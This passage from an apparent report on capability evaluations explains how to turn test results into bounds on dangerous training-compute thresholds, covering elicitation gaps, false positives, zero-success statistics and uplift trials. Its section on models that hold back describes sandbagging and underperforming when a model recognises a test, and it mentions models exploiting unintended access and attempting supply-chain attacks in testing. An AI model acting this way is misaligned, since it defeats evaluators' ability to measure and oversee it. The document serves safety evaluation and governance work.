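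How much a remembered answer counts as evidence depends on the threshold. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different known one and used it to get in. This is poor evidence that Astra can exploit an unfamiliar flaw. But if the threshold is the ability to break into systems whose owners haven't installed the latest updates, the success counts, since a real attacker could do the same.

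### Help from tools, data and experts

C* is defined for a stated elicitation effort, so a model may use tools as long as the user in question could obtain them. The analyst has to record which tools it used. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the consultancy noze, quotes two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, from ARC Prize, which runs the test. Astra scored 63% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99% with a new one. The training compute was the same for both scores. If the dangerous level were 90%, Astra would count as reaching it only for users with the new harness.

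Running a test with and without the tools shows how much they contribute. On World-Class Bio, a test of biological knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, SecureBio reports 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex harness and about 68% without it. The score therefore comes from the model rather than the harness.

Expert help is harder to separate from the model's contribution. In August 2026, according to CSIS, researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project also needed expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models, computational filtering, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. An analyst who recorded the result as "AI can design working viruses", and set the upper end of the threshold range at the compute used to train the genome model, would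 credit the model with much of the team's work.

That objection is weaker if the threshold concerns a well-equipped laboratory, which already has the staff and the machines. CSIS recommends asking what a model adds to the resources a particular user already has. The same result can therefore count as a positive under Anthropic's 2025 ASL-4 threshold, which concerns state programmes, but not under ASL-3, which concerns people with basic technical training.

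Test designers can make a positive finding easier to attribute to the model by restricting what the experts contribute. Turner reports that OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas from GPT-6.2 Astra with minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might. They found the model weak at this. If they had found it strong, the minimal prompts would have made it harder to attribute the ideas to the experts. Some doubt would have remained, because an expert can recognise one good idea among twenty bad ones where a novice might miss it.

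### How often a harmless model passes

Specificity, or q, is the probability that an evaluation gives a negative result when the model lacks the capability. If q is 0.9, one in ten models without the capability will test positive. Few developers publish an estimate of q, so the analyst usually has to judge it from the design of the evaluation.

Question sets can have low specificity because a model can score well without the knowledge they are meant to test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) checked whether three models could answer WMDP's biology questions without seeing the question text. All three chose the correct answer on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). If a model with no knowledge of biology picked up the same cues and guessed among four options on the remaining questions, it would score about 49%, almost twice the 25% expected from chance. A pass mark of 45% would then produce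 a false positive. Removing those 405 questions, as *Deep Ignorance* did, raises the test's specificity but doesn't make the test any more like building a weapon.

End-to-end demonstrations usually have higher specificity. A model can't easily guess its way through an attack in which every step has to work, and testers can confirm success by checking whether the exploit runs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware without planted vulnerabilities. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. A model without hacking skill would be unlikely to reach 39% on the Hard challenges, so these results are good evidence that Astra meets a threshold at that level, but they provide no evidence that it meets an Elite one.

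An end-to-end test isn't necessarily highly specific. In AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, models mistakenly got extra access, which made success easier than intended. Biological simulations are probably less specific than cyber tests, because cyber tests can use real software in isolation, while biological simulations have to use substitutes for the dangerous organism and often for the laboratory.

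One way to estimate q is to run the test on models that almost certainly lack the capability and count how many pass. This probably gives too high a figure for newer models, because an old, weak model may miss loopholes that a stronger but still harmless one would exploit. Sol's record with METR suggests this is a real concern.

Small differences in q matter because the smallest model with a positive result sets the upper end of the interval. Suppose models A, B and C in the running example all lack the capability and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one tests positive is 27% if q is 0.9 and 3% if q is 0.99. A false positive would lower the upper end from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁵ or less, and a regulator might then set the cap needlessly low.

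Readers often can't check a published positive thoroughly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with a reporting standard and found all of them weak on examples of the test material and details of the elicitation conditions. The analyst can then calculate the upper end with and without the doubtful result. Losing model E's result alone would raise the upper end only to 3×10²⁶ FLOP. But if E and F both passed the same undisclosed question set, a flaw in the set would discredit both results, and the interval would have no upper end.

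## Counting attempts: what zero successes can show

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in ten tries on average will often fail every try in a short test. Testers can therefore miss a capability through bad luck, even if their prompts and tools are as good as those of the user they are worried about. We assume for now that they are. Better scaffolds or larger budgets might raise the success rate, but with both held fixed, the strength of the evidence from a run of failures depends only on how many failures there were and how independent they were.

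### The limit after n failures

Let s be the per-attempt success rate, the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − s)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any value of s that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives solves (1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05, so the exact 95% upper limit is

s_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

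The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. This shortcut is the "rule of three", which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983 under the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper limit on s | Rule of three | Chance of this record if s = 0.1 |
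|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | below 0.01% |

After ten failures, the true success rate could still be one in four. The last column reverses the calculation. A model that succeeds 10% of the time fails all ten attempts 35% of the time, and testers need 29 attempts to get that below 5%. A test's power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. Here, power is the upper limit on the test's sensitivity, p, which is the probability that an evaluation reports a capability the model has. For s = 0.1, p is at most 0.65 with ten attempts and 0.96 with thirty.

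Whether a 10% success rate is dangerous depends on how often the user can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, someone with B attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)^B. If s is 5%, there is a 60% chance that ten test attempts all fail, yet a user with fifty attempts has a 92% chance of success. To be 95% confident that a user with B attempts has less than an even chance, the testers need about 4.3 × B failures and no successes. To show with the same confidence that the user's chance is below 10%, they need about 28 × B. Ten failures are therefore enough to rule out an even chance only for a user who tries at most twice. That may be useful when each attempt takes months of laboratory work, but it is of little use for hacking, where a user can run the same attack a hundred times overnight.

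### Ten attempts at a network attack

Besides Zero Energy, AISI has a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, all ten attempts would fail about half the time, and a count of successes would not distinguish Mythos Preview from earlier models.

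Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also had ten attempts each at the full budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and neither finished. Their success rates could be as high as 26%, so their intervals overlap considerably with Mythos Preview's. Several older models had only five attempts at that budget, so their rates could be as high as 45%. If Mythos Preview's true rate is 30%, it would fail all of five attempts 17% of the time.

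A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model) had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but if the two versions were equally good, a gap this large between two samples of ten would still turn up about a third of the time. For GPT-5.5, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported 2 of 10 and AISI's later post reported 3 of 10, a difference too small to be informative.

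Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May. An analyst who had recorded attacks on industrial systems as "ruled out" after April's failure would have had to change that entry within weeks. AISI had warned against that reading because the model got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure showed little about the industrial part.

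### One success in thirty attempts

Anthropic counts a Cybench hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts, so an unsolved challenge means 30 failures. With 95% confidence, the model's success rate on that challenge is at most 9.5%. Opus 4.1 left 17 of the 35 challenges unsolved. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one of the 17 could easily be wrong. A limit of about 18% holds for all 17 challenges at once with 95% confidence.

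The rule makes the number of solved challenges depend on the number of attempts. A challenge that a model passes 2% of the time has a 45% chance of counting as solved with 30 attempts and an 18% chance with 10. Scores from developers with different rules aren't comparable. The rise from 16 solved challenges for Opus 4 to 18 for Opus 4.1 could be luck. Luck could also explain the results for the simulated walking robot, where one trial in 30 beat the threshold for each model. If the true rate is one in 30, a fresh set of 30 trials has a 36% chance of containing no successes.

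More attempts also raise the chance of a false positive. If a loophole lets a model without the capability pass 1% of attempts, it will pass at least once in 30 attempts 26% of the time, which lowers the test's specificity to 0.74. So someone should read the transcript of a single success in 30 attempts before it counts towards an upper bound on threshold compute.

### Many attempts at few tasks

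Ten attempts at one task give less evidence about a model's capability than one attempt at each of ten tasks. If the task depends on a trick the model doesn't know, the model will probably fail every time, and the nine repeats add almost no evidence about tasks that need other tricks. A capability threshold usually concerns a whole class of tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends mainly on how many of them the testers sampled.

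The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective number of attempts. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of three tasks and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 30 attempts count as about 5.5 independent ones, and the upper limit is 42% instead of 9.5%. This is an approximation, and developers seldom publish ρ, but it suggests how much treating attempts as independent can understate the upper limit.

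AISI's estimates of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. To show the resulting uncertainty, AISI randomly resamples both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times and reports how much the estimates vary. In presenting HiBayES, its statistical method for data of this kind, AISI warns that ignoring how repeated runs are grouped within tasks, and tasks within domains, can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

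Expert red-teaming is the extreme case. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. After one failed trial, the upper limit on s is 95%, which rules out very little. Fourteen experts working separately would have to fail before the limit dropped below 20%.

### Partial progress

A model that gets stuck at step 2 of The Last Ones scores zero, as does one that gets stuck at step 30, but counting completed steps distinguishes them. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, so Opus 4.6 was not failing at the start. But the average number of steps doesn't give the probability of finishing, because one hard step can block every run.

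In 2024 Phuong and colleagues proposed the milestone method for estimating such a probability. Testers split a task into ordered stages, start the model at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. On one task with four stages, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at every stage, and Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task below one in 2,700 at the 97.5% level. Forty failed attempts at the complete task would have supported a limit of only about one in 11 at the same level.

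The method can also make a model look much safer than it is. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared its estimates with the results of 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. When a run counted as a success only if the model passed every stage in order, the estimates were good, and the true success rate fell outside the confidence interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, as it would for a real user, the true rate fell outside on seven of the ten tasks. The method consistently underestimated success because models found routes that the testers hadn't planned for. An alternative, in which an expert picks the best of several proposed actions at each step, did even worse. Its formula multiplies the estimate by at most one half per step, so a task of ten trivial steps gets an estimated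 success rate of at most about one in a thousand.

The number of attempts that zero successes can vouch for also depends on how much progress an attacker loses by failing. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Gemini record and asked how many attempts a user could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt. Based on the forty test failures, the answer is up to 185 attempts if a failure sends the user back to the start, but only ten if the user keeps every stage already passed. A hacker who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so the lower figure is probably more accurate for cyberattacks.

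Both figures assume that the stages fail independently. If one hidden factor determines whether the model can do any of them, such as whether it understands the type of network, a model that passes one stage passes them all, and multiplying the rates gives a badly wrong estimate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test results can't be used to check this assumption.

### A trial with too few successes

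A comparison between two groups can also come out negative for lack of data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished all three, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

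The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI making success much rarer or more than twice as common. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Using the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which means it would miss a true doubling nearly two times in three.

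A statistical model fitted after the fact pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which the pass-or-fail outcome did not show. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

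A finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't rule out dangerous uplift. If the analyst defines the dangerous level as a doubling of novices' success rate, the result is inconclusive, because 2 lies inside the interval. A tripling lies outside it, so the trial is evidence against uplift of that size, though only for novices and mid-2025 models. Participants could also switch freely between models from three companies, so if the trial had found a large effect, it would have been hard to say which model's training compute to use as the upper bound.

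### When a clean sheet is strong evidence

Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group, wrote *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the July 2026 preprint behind the earlier comparison of a clean record with one observed harm. She works out where the balance tips for 520 prompts, the size of a public set called AdvBench. If h is the unacceptable harm rate and h/2 the alternative, a clean record multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

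((1 − h) / (1 − h/2))ⁿ

If h is 1%, this comes to about 0.07, so finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts divides the odds of the unacceptable rate against the acceptable one by about 14. Even one harmful output favours the lower rate, since a rate of 1% would be expected to produce about five. If h is 0.1%, finding none multiplies the odds by 0.77, while finding one multiplies them by 1.54 and is the stronger evidence. The two are equally strong when h is about 0.13%. That value is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, and it assumes the prompts are independent, which prompts written from a few templates are not.

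Both hypotheses allow that the model can produce the output, and they differ only on how often it does so under this fixed prompting procedure. If a model knows how to make a pathogen but reveals it only to someone who asks in a way the prompts don't cover, 520 prompts will find nothing, and so will 520,000 more from the same templates. Kaur concludes that zero successes, in any number of attempts, are almost no evidence about whether the model is capable under any procedure. A reproduced success multiplies the odds that it is capable by one over the test's false-positive rate, or by 20 if that rate is 5%.

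But threshold compute assumes a stated elicitation effort, so a negative finding can still be substantial evidence. It multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by (1 − p)/q, where p is the test's sensitivity and q its specificity. If both are 0.9, one failed campaign divides those odds by nine. Kaur estimates that testers would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to get equally strong evidence from a harm rate of 0.1%. The direct way to measure p is to run the same test on a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the result.

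Suppose models A, B and C in the running example each failed ten attempts. If each could succeed 10% of the time, each had a 35% chance of failing all ten, but the chance that all three would do so is only 4%. If they do have that ability, a testing weakness common to all three explains the negatives much better than bad luck, and repeating the same prompts would not expose it.

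## Judging the elicitation behind a negative finding

The tests of models A, B and C may all have found nothing because they shared a weakness, most obviously poor elicitation. If testers write clumsy prompts, withhold tools or allow too little computing time, a model can fail every attempt and still succeed for a user who does better. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the testers got from the model and what a specified, better-resourced user could get. Anyone who uses a negative finding as the lower end of the interval for threshold compute has to judge how large this gap might be, and researchers disagree about whether that can be done.

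### Whether failures can bound a capability

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can't establish upper bounds on what a model can do. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance, so a better prompt, a new tool or some extra training could always turn a failure into a success. Models can also learn a missing skill during a task from the instructions and examples they are given. A model that narrowly fails every component of an attack might therefore carry out the whole attack if a user shows it how.

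This is a good argument against claims about the most that anyone could ever get from a model. It is weaker against estimates of C*, which assume a stated date and elicitation effort. Barnett and Thiergart accept that only the capabilities humans can elicit matter for misuse, and that testers could in principle rule out misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They thought the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of this. Testers may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, but these last only while the developer keeps the weights (the trained parameters) secret. Barnett and Thiergart expected testers to outdo amateurs but not necessarily states.

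A failed evaluation is substantial evidence that a capability is absent if the test has high sensitivity, even without an optimal elicitation method. The lack of an optimal method therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a failed evaluation is not strong evidence on its own.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a more practical standard: testers should put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. The paper acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved further, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. They could put in more quality-weighted effort than the attacker, but Google DeepMind considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort.

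Matching the attacker is a weaker standard than it sounds. If a team of testers and an attacker are equally good, and luck decides which of them finds the better method, the attacker does better half the time. With ten such attackers working separately, at least one beats the testers ten times in eleven. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may be able to accept that risk, because it can restrict access when somebody finds a better method. A regulator who has set a cap too high can't take back the models that people have already trained and published, so for a cap the extra effort to outdo attackers seems worth it.

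*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that failed elicitation can bound the risk from a specific kind of user. The developer tests the model with a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as the user it is worried about. If the team fails, the user presumably would too. In the post's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled. Judging the elicitation then means comparing the labour and skills of the two groups, which people can at least check.

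The comparison is more trustworthy for hacking than for biology, where the contractors' extra skill only helps them with proxies.

The bound also holds only for a fixed situation, and methods improve. Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. It suggests forecasting the improvements or rerunning the tests as methods advance, since the testers can read the same published research as the terrorists. Rerunning works as long as the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond. A training cap may not keep it there, because a model trained below the cap is legal and, unless another rule forbids it, its developer can publish the weights. Anyone could then apply new methods to the model for years afterwards. Negative findings are therefore better support for a cap that the regulator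 reviews often than for one meant to last.

### Models that hold back

The argument so far assumes that the model does its best. A model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, would let it underperform only when tested.

In the theoretical paper *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a general limit on what testers can learn from a model's behaviour. If a model can tell apart everything that its testers can, it could in principle behave exactly as a weaker model would, and harder questions would not reveal the difference. A weaker model can't imitate a stronger one in this way, because a model that can't tell two situations apart can't respond to them differently. Success therefore shows that a model can draw a distinction, but failure shows an inability to draw it only if the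 model is cooperating. Mahran concludes that any safety argument based on behavioural tests alone must assume this cooperation.

The theorem shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is easy or common. The model would have to know how the weaker model's behaviour looks to the testers. The theorem also doesn't make failure suspicious, because honestly weak models fail too. Mahran shows that a detector that treated failure as a sign of concealment would flag those models while missing a perfect imitator.

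If a model holds back from everyone, an attacker gets no more from it than the testers did, so the lower bound on C* still holds for misuse, though not for harm the model might cause on its own initiative. If the model holds back only when it recognises a test, the bound fails. Redwood Research thought the models of its time were barely on the edge of this kind of reasoning, but thezvi already suspects GPT-6.2 of recognising biology tests and holding back. The problem probably grows with capability, so model C is more likely than model A to have recognised its tests. This matters because the largest model ruled out sets the lower end of the interval.

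Testers can look for evidence that a model is cooperating. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can work out a strategy for deliberately underperforming, whether its scores fall below the trend for earlier models, and whether it does oddly badly on easy tasks compared with hard ones. Developers can also build a model that withholds a known ability and see whether their elicitation recovers it. Success is encouraging, though an artificial weakness may be easier to remove than one that arose in ordinary training.

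### What a negative finding can claim

Each of these arguments rules out the unqualified claim that "the model can't do it". A negative finding can support a claim about what a specified actor with specified resources would get from the model. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write that developers are already moving towards asking what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time.

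For model C, such a claim might read as follows. In March 2026, five professional hackers with two months and $50,000 of computing time could not get a version of the model without safety training to break into a defended network. A single hacker with less skill, less money and the methods public at that date would probably have failed too, assuming the model didn't deliberately underperform in the tests. This is enough to code C as ruled out for the lone hacker. For a state intelligence service with a hundred hackers, C is undecided, because nobody has tested what such a service could get the model to do.

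Each outcome code must therefore specify an actor as well as a model and a threshold, and C* can differ between actors. A regulator concerned about states needs a lower C* than one concerned about individuals, and has fewer negative findings to estimate it from.

### How large the gap has been

The best-known example of a large gap comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. According to Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them in the first published result. Project Naptime, from Google's Project Zero security team, then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. An analyst who had recorded the model as unable to exploit buffer overflows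 would have been wrong, and the improvement required no extra training compute.

Most of the gain came from the scaffold, and the last 29 points came from more attempts. Google DeepMind attributes the improvement to tool use and step-by-step reasoning, among other techniques. The original 5% was thus a fair measure of what a user without those techniques would get, but it greatly understated what a hacker would get. Testers can underestimate a model enormously when they leave out ordinary tools. The case is weaker evidence about evaluations in 2026, when testers routinely provide those tools.

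METR measured the gap more systematically in 2024, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4 and 195 tasks for AI agents, such as repairing a server or building a small website. With a simple scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before any fine-tuning, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR estimated that OpenAI's later training added 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, an 8-point gain that was not statistically significant.

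METR read this as tentative evidence that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gain could be anything from nothing to about 16 points if the errors were independent. Even a gain in the middle of that range would matter for a model close to the threshold.

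METR listed reasons its estimates might be wrong in either direction. It chose tasks on which it expected these agents to differ and spent only a day or two on prompts for the original model, both of which could exaggerate the gap. The estimates could also be too low, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, left out several obvious techniques, and did not test dangerous capabilities in particular. OpenAI had presumably optimised GPT-4 for ordinary office and coding work, so tasks closer to an attack may have had more room for easy improvement.

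### Measuring the gap in training compute

A gain of 8 points on one test can't be compared directly with a gain of 8 points on another, and neither is in units that help to estimate C*. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, solve this by converting gains into training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain, g, is the factor of extra training compute that would improve performance as much as the better elicitation does. There are four steps:

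1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the second score without the improvement.
4. Divide: g = C′/C.

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs as well with a new tool as a 5×10²⁴ FLOP model does without it, g is 5. An analyst can then correct a lower bound on C* by dividing a model's training compute by g.

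The third step is the hard one because nobody trains a new model just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and often got only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer was trained with about 1.5×10²² FLOP and fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1×10²³ FLOP, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Matching Toolformer on these tests without tools would therefore take more compute than GPT-3 used, so g is over 20. On translation, the tools made no significant difference, so g is about 1.

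Where they had scores for two unassisted models of different sizes, Davidson and colleagues could also estimate g by assuming that the score rises by a constant amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. If R times as much compute adds D points and the improvement adds d points, then

g = R^(d/D)

For one method of checking mathematical reasoning, 200 times the compute added 20 points and the method added 8, so g is 200^(8/20), or about 8. When compute has little effect on the score, g is very sensitive to the size of that effect. LATS is an agent that searches through possible actions and learns from its failures. For a question-answering test, Davidson and colleagues used a 15-point difference between two models, one with ten times the compute of the other, and a 39-point gain from LATS, which gives a g of about 400. If the two models had differed by 20 points, g would have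 been about 90.

The table gives a selection of their estimates, with the extra compute each technique costs.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain (g) | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; about 1 on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark; about 2 on two others | 0 | 5 to 50 |
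| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
| LATS agent | over 10 on programming | 0 | 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Six ways of training on and selecting code (AlphaCode) | about 6 on coding | 0.45% | under 2 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | over 67 on mathematics; about 5 on science | 10% | 1 |
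| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions; about 1 on many language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the gains exceed 5, and many exceed 20. They are worrying because someone who could never afford to train a model like GPT-4 could often afford to improve it. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, and fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as training.

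An analyst shouldn't simply take a number from the table, however. Most of the figures are lower bounds, so the true gains may be larger. But researchers may also have tested their techniques on the benchmarks where they work best, and a very large g can just mean that extra training compute barely improves scores on that benchmark. InstructGPT's gain is huge for following instructions because its developers trained it to do that. Gains also depend on scale. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains in newer ones. They gave no estimate for several agent scaffolds because the bare model can't do the task, which leaves no baseline to compare against. Many dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack, present the same problem.

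The choice of baseline matters most. Davidson and colleagues usually measured a technique's gain over little or no elicitation, while an elicitation gap is measured from what the testers did. If the testers already used tools and chain-of-thought prompting, an attacker can't get the same gains again. Suppose the best available elicitation has a g of 20 over a bare model, and the testers achieved 10. If gains multiply, the remaining gap is 2.

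METR's figures suggest a gap of about that size. If the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 was also worth 26 points, and GPT-4 took ten times the compute, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, then METR's own improvements, worth 8 points, have a g of 10^(8/26), or about 2. At the top of the margin, 16 points, g is about 4. These estimates are very rough because OpenAI has not published either model's compute, but they are a better starting point than 20 for a competently trained model. For a test that left out basic tools, like the first run of CyberSecEval 2, 20 may be too low.

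The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions research in which elicitation was worth five to twenty times the training compute. This is presumably the work of Davidson and colleagues, but they reported most gains as above five times and some as above twenty times, so their figures don't support twenty as a ceiling.

### Gains the testers may not see

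Elicitation has changed since 2023, and the largest gains may now come from resources that testers don't have. Goemans and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. Their position paper has no new measurements, but it gives several kinds of examples.

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computing power when the model runs. With a new technique for this, a version of the small open model Qwen3 performed on a par with OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
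- **Systems gain** comes from tools, scaffolds and specialised fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown vulnerability. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
- **Asset gain** comes from restricted resources, such as classified data on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws.

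Inference gain is the easiest to include in a test, since the testers can buy more computing time. Systems gain is harder, because outsiders keep inventing scaffolds that the testers didn't think of, and anyone can use a good design once it is published. Goemans and colleagues expect basic tools to help less as models improve, but complex systems to help more. If so, an analyst can't estimate g on an old model and apply it to a new one. Strong models may have small gaps on simple tasks and large ones on long attacks.

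Asset gain is the hardest to estimate, since most testers have no access to the assets. Goemans and colleagues, citing Davidson and colleagues, say that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. The closest match in Davidson and colleagues' work is a g of 1,700 for fine-tuning on scientific papers, measured on a mathematics benchmark. That figure comes from the formula above, and they found some of the formula's estimates implausibly high. Asset gain could still be large, but this figure is weak evidence for it. Asset gain hardly matters for a cap aimed at amateurs, since they don't have the assets either.

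Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do. Many of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. This suggests that weak models don't become dangerous through scaffolding alone, which is some comfort to a regulator. It is less reassuring about a model just below the threshold, where the lower end of the interval lies.

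The consultancy noze quotes scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 of 63% with the standard harness and 99% with a new one. The gap suggests how much a strong model's performance can depend on the software around it. Using one standard harness is sensible for comparing models but a poor basis for a negative finding, because a real user would choose whichever harness worked best.

Calculating g requires the two scores and an estimate of the compute a model would need to reach 99% with the standard harness. The puzzles also don't test a dangerous capability, so the size of the jump may not carry over to one.

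### Grading the elicitation in a published report

The AI Security Institute wrote a checklist to standardise its own researchers' elicitation experiments. The checklist covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study, avoiding data leakage, fixing egregious failures, giving the model suitable tools, exhausting the useful prompting techniques and reporting negative as well as positive results. An analyst can use the same checklist to grade other people's work. The table adds questions about the model version, the budget, the model's cooperation and the date, which matter for a bound on C*.

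| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the testers stand in for? | A named actor, with skills, expertise and computing budget | "No significant risk", with no user specified |
| Which version did they test? | One without safety training | Only the public version, with refusals counted as failures |
| How much did elicitation add? | A simple baseline next to the best score | A single final score |
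| Did the model have the actor's tools? | A description of the tools and scaffold | Plain chat, for work that people do with software |
| What else did the testers try? | Several prompts and fine-tuning, including what didn't help | One prompt or one unmodified scaffold |
| Did anyone read the failures? | Causes of failure, with faults fixed and tests rerun | Only a success rate |
| Was the budget large enough? | Scores at several budgets, levelling off | One budget, with the score still rising |
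| Did they tune on separate tasks? | Different tasks for tuning and testing | No information about the tuning tasks |
| Was the model trying? | Checks for holding back and for awareness of the test | No mention of either |
| When did they test, and will they repeat it? | A date and a condition for retesting | A permanent verdict |

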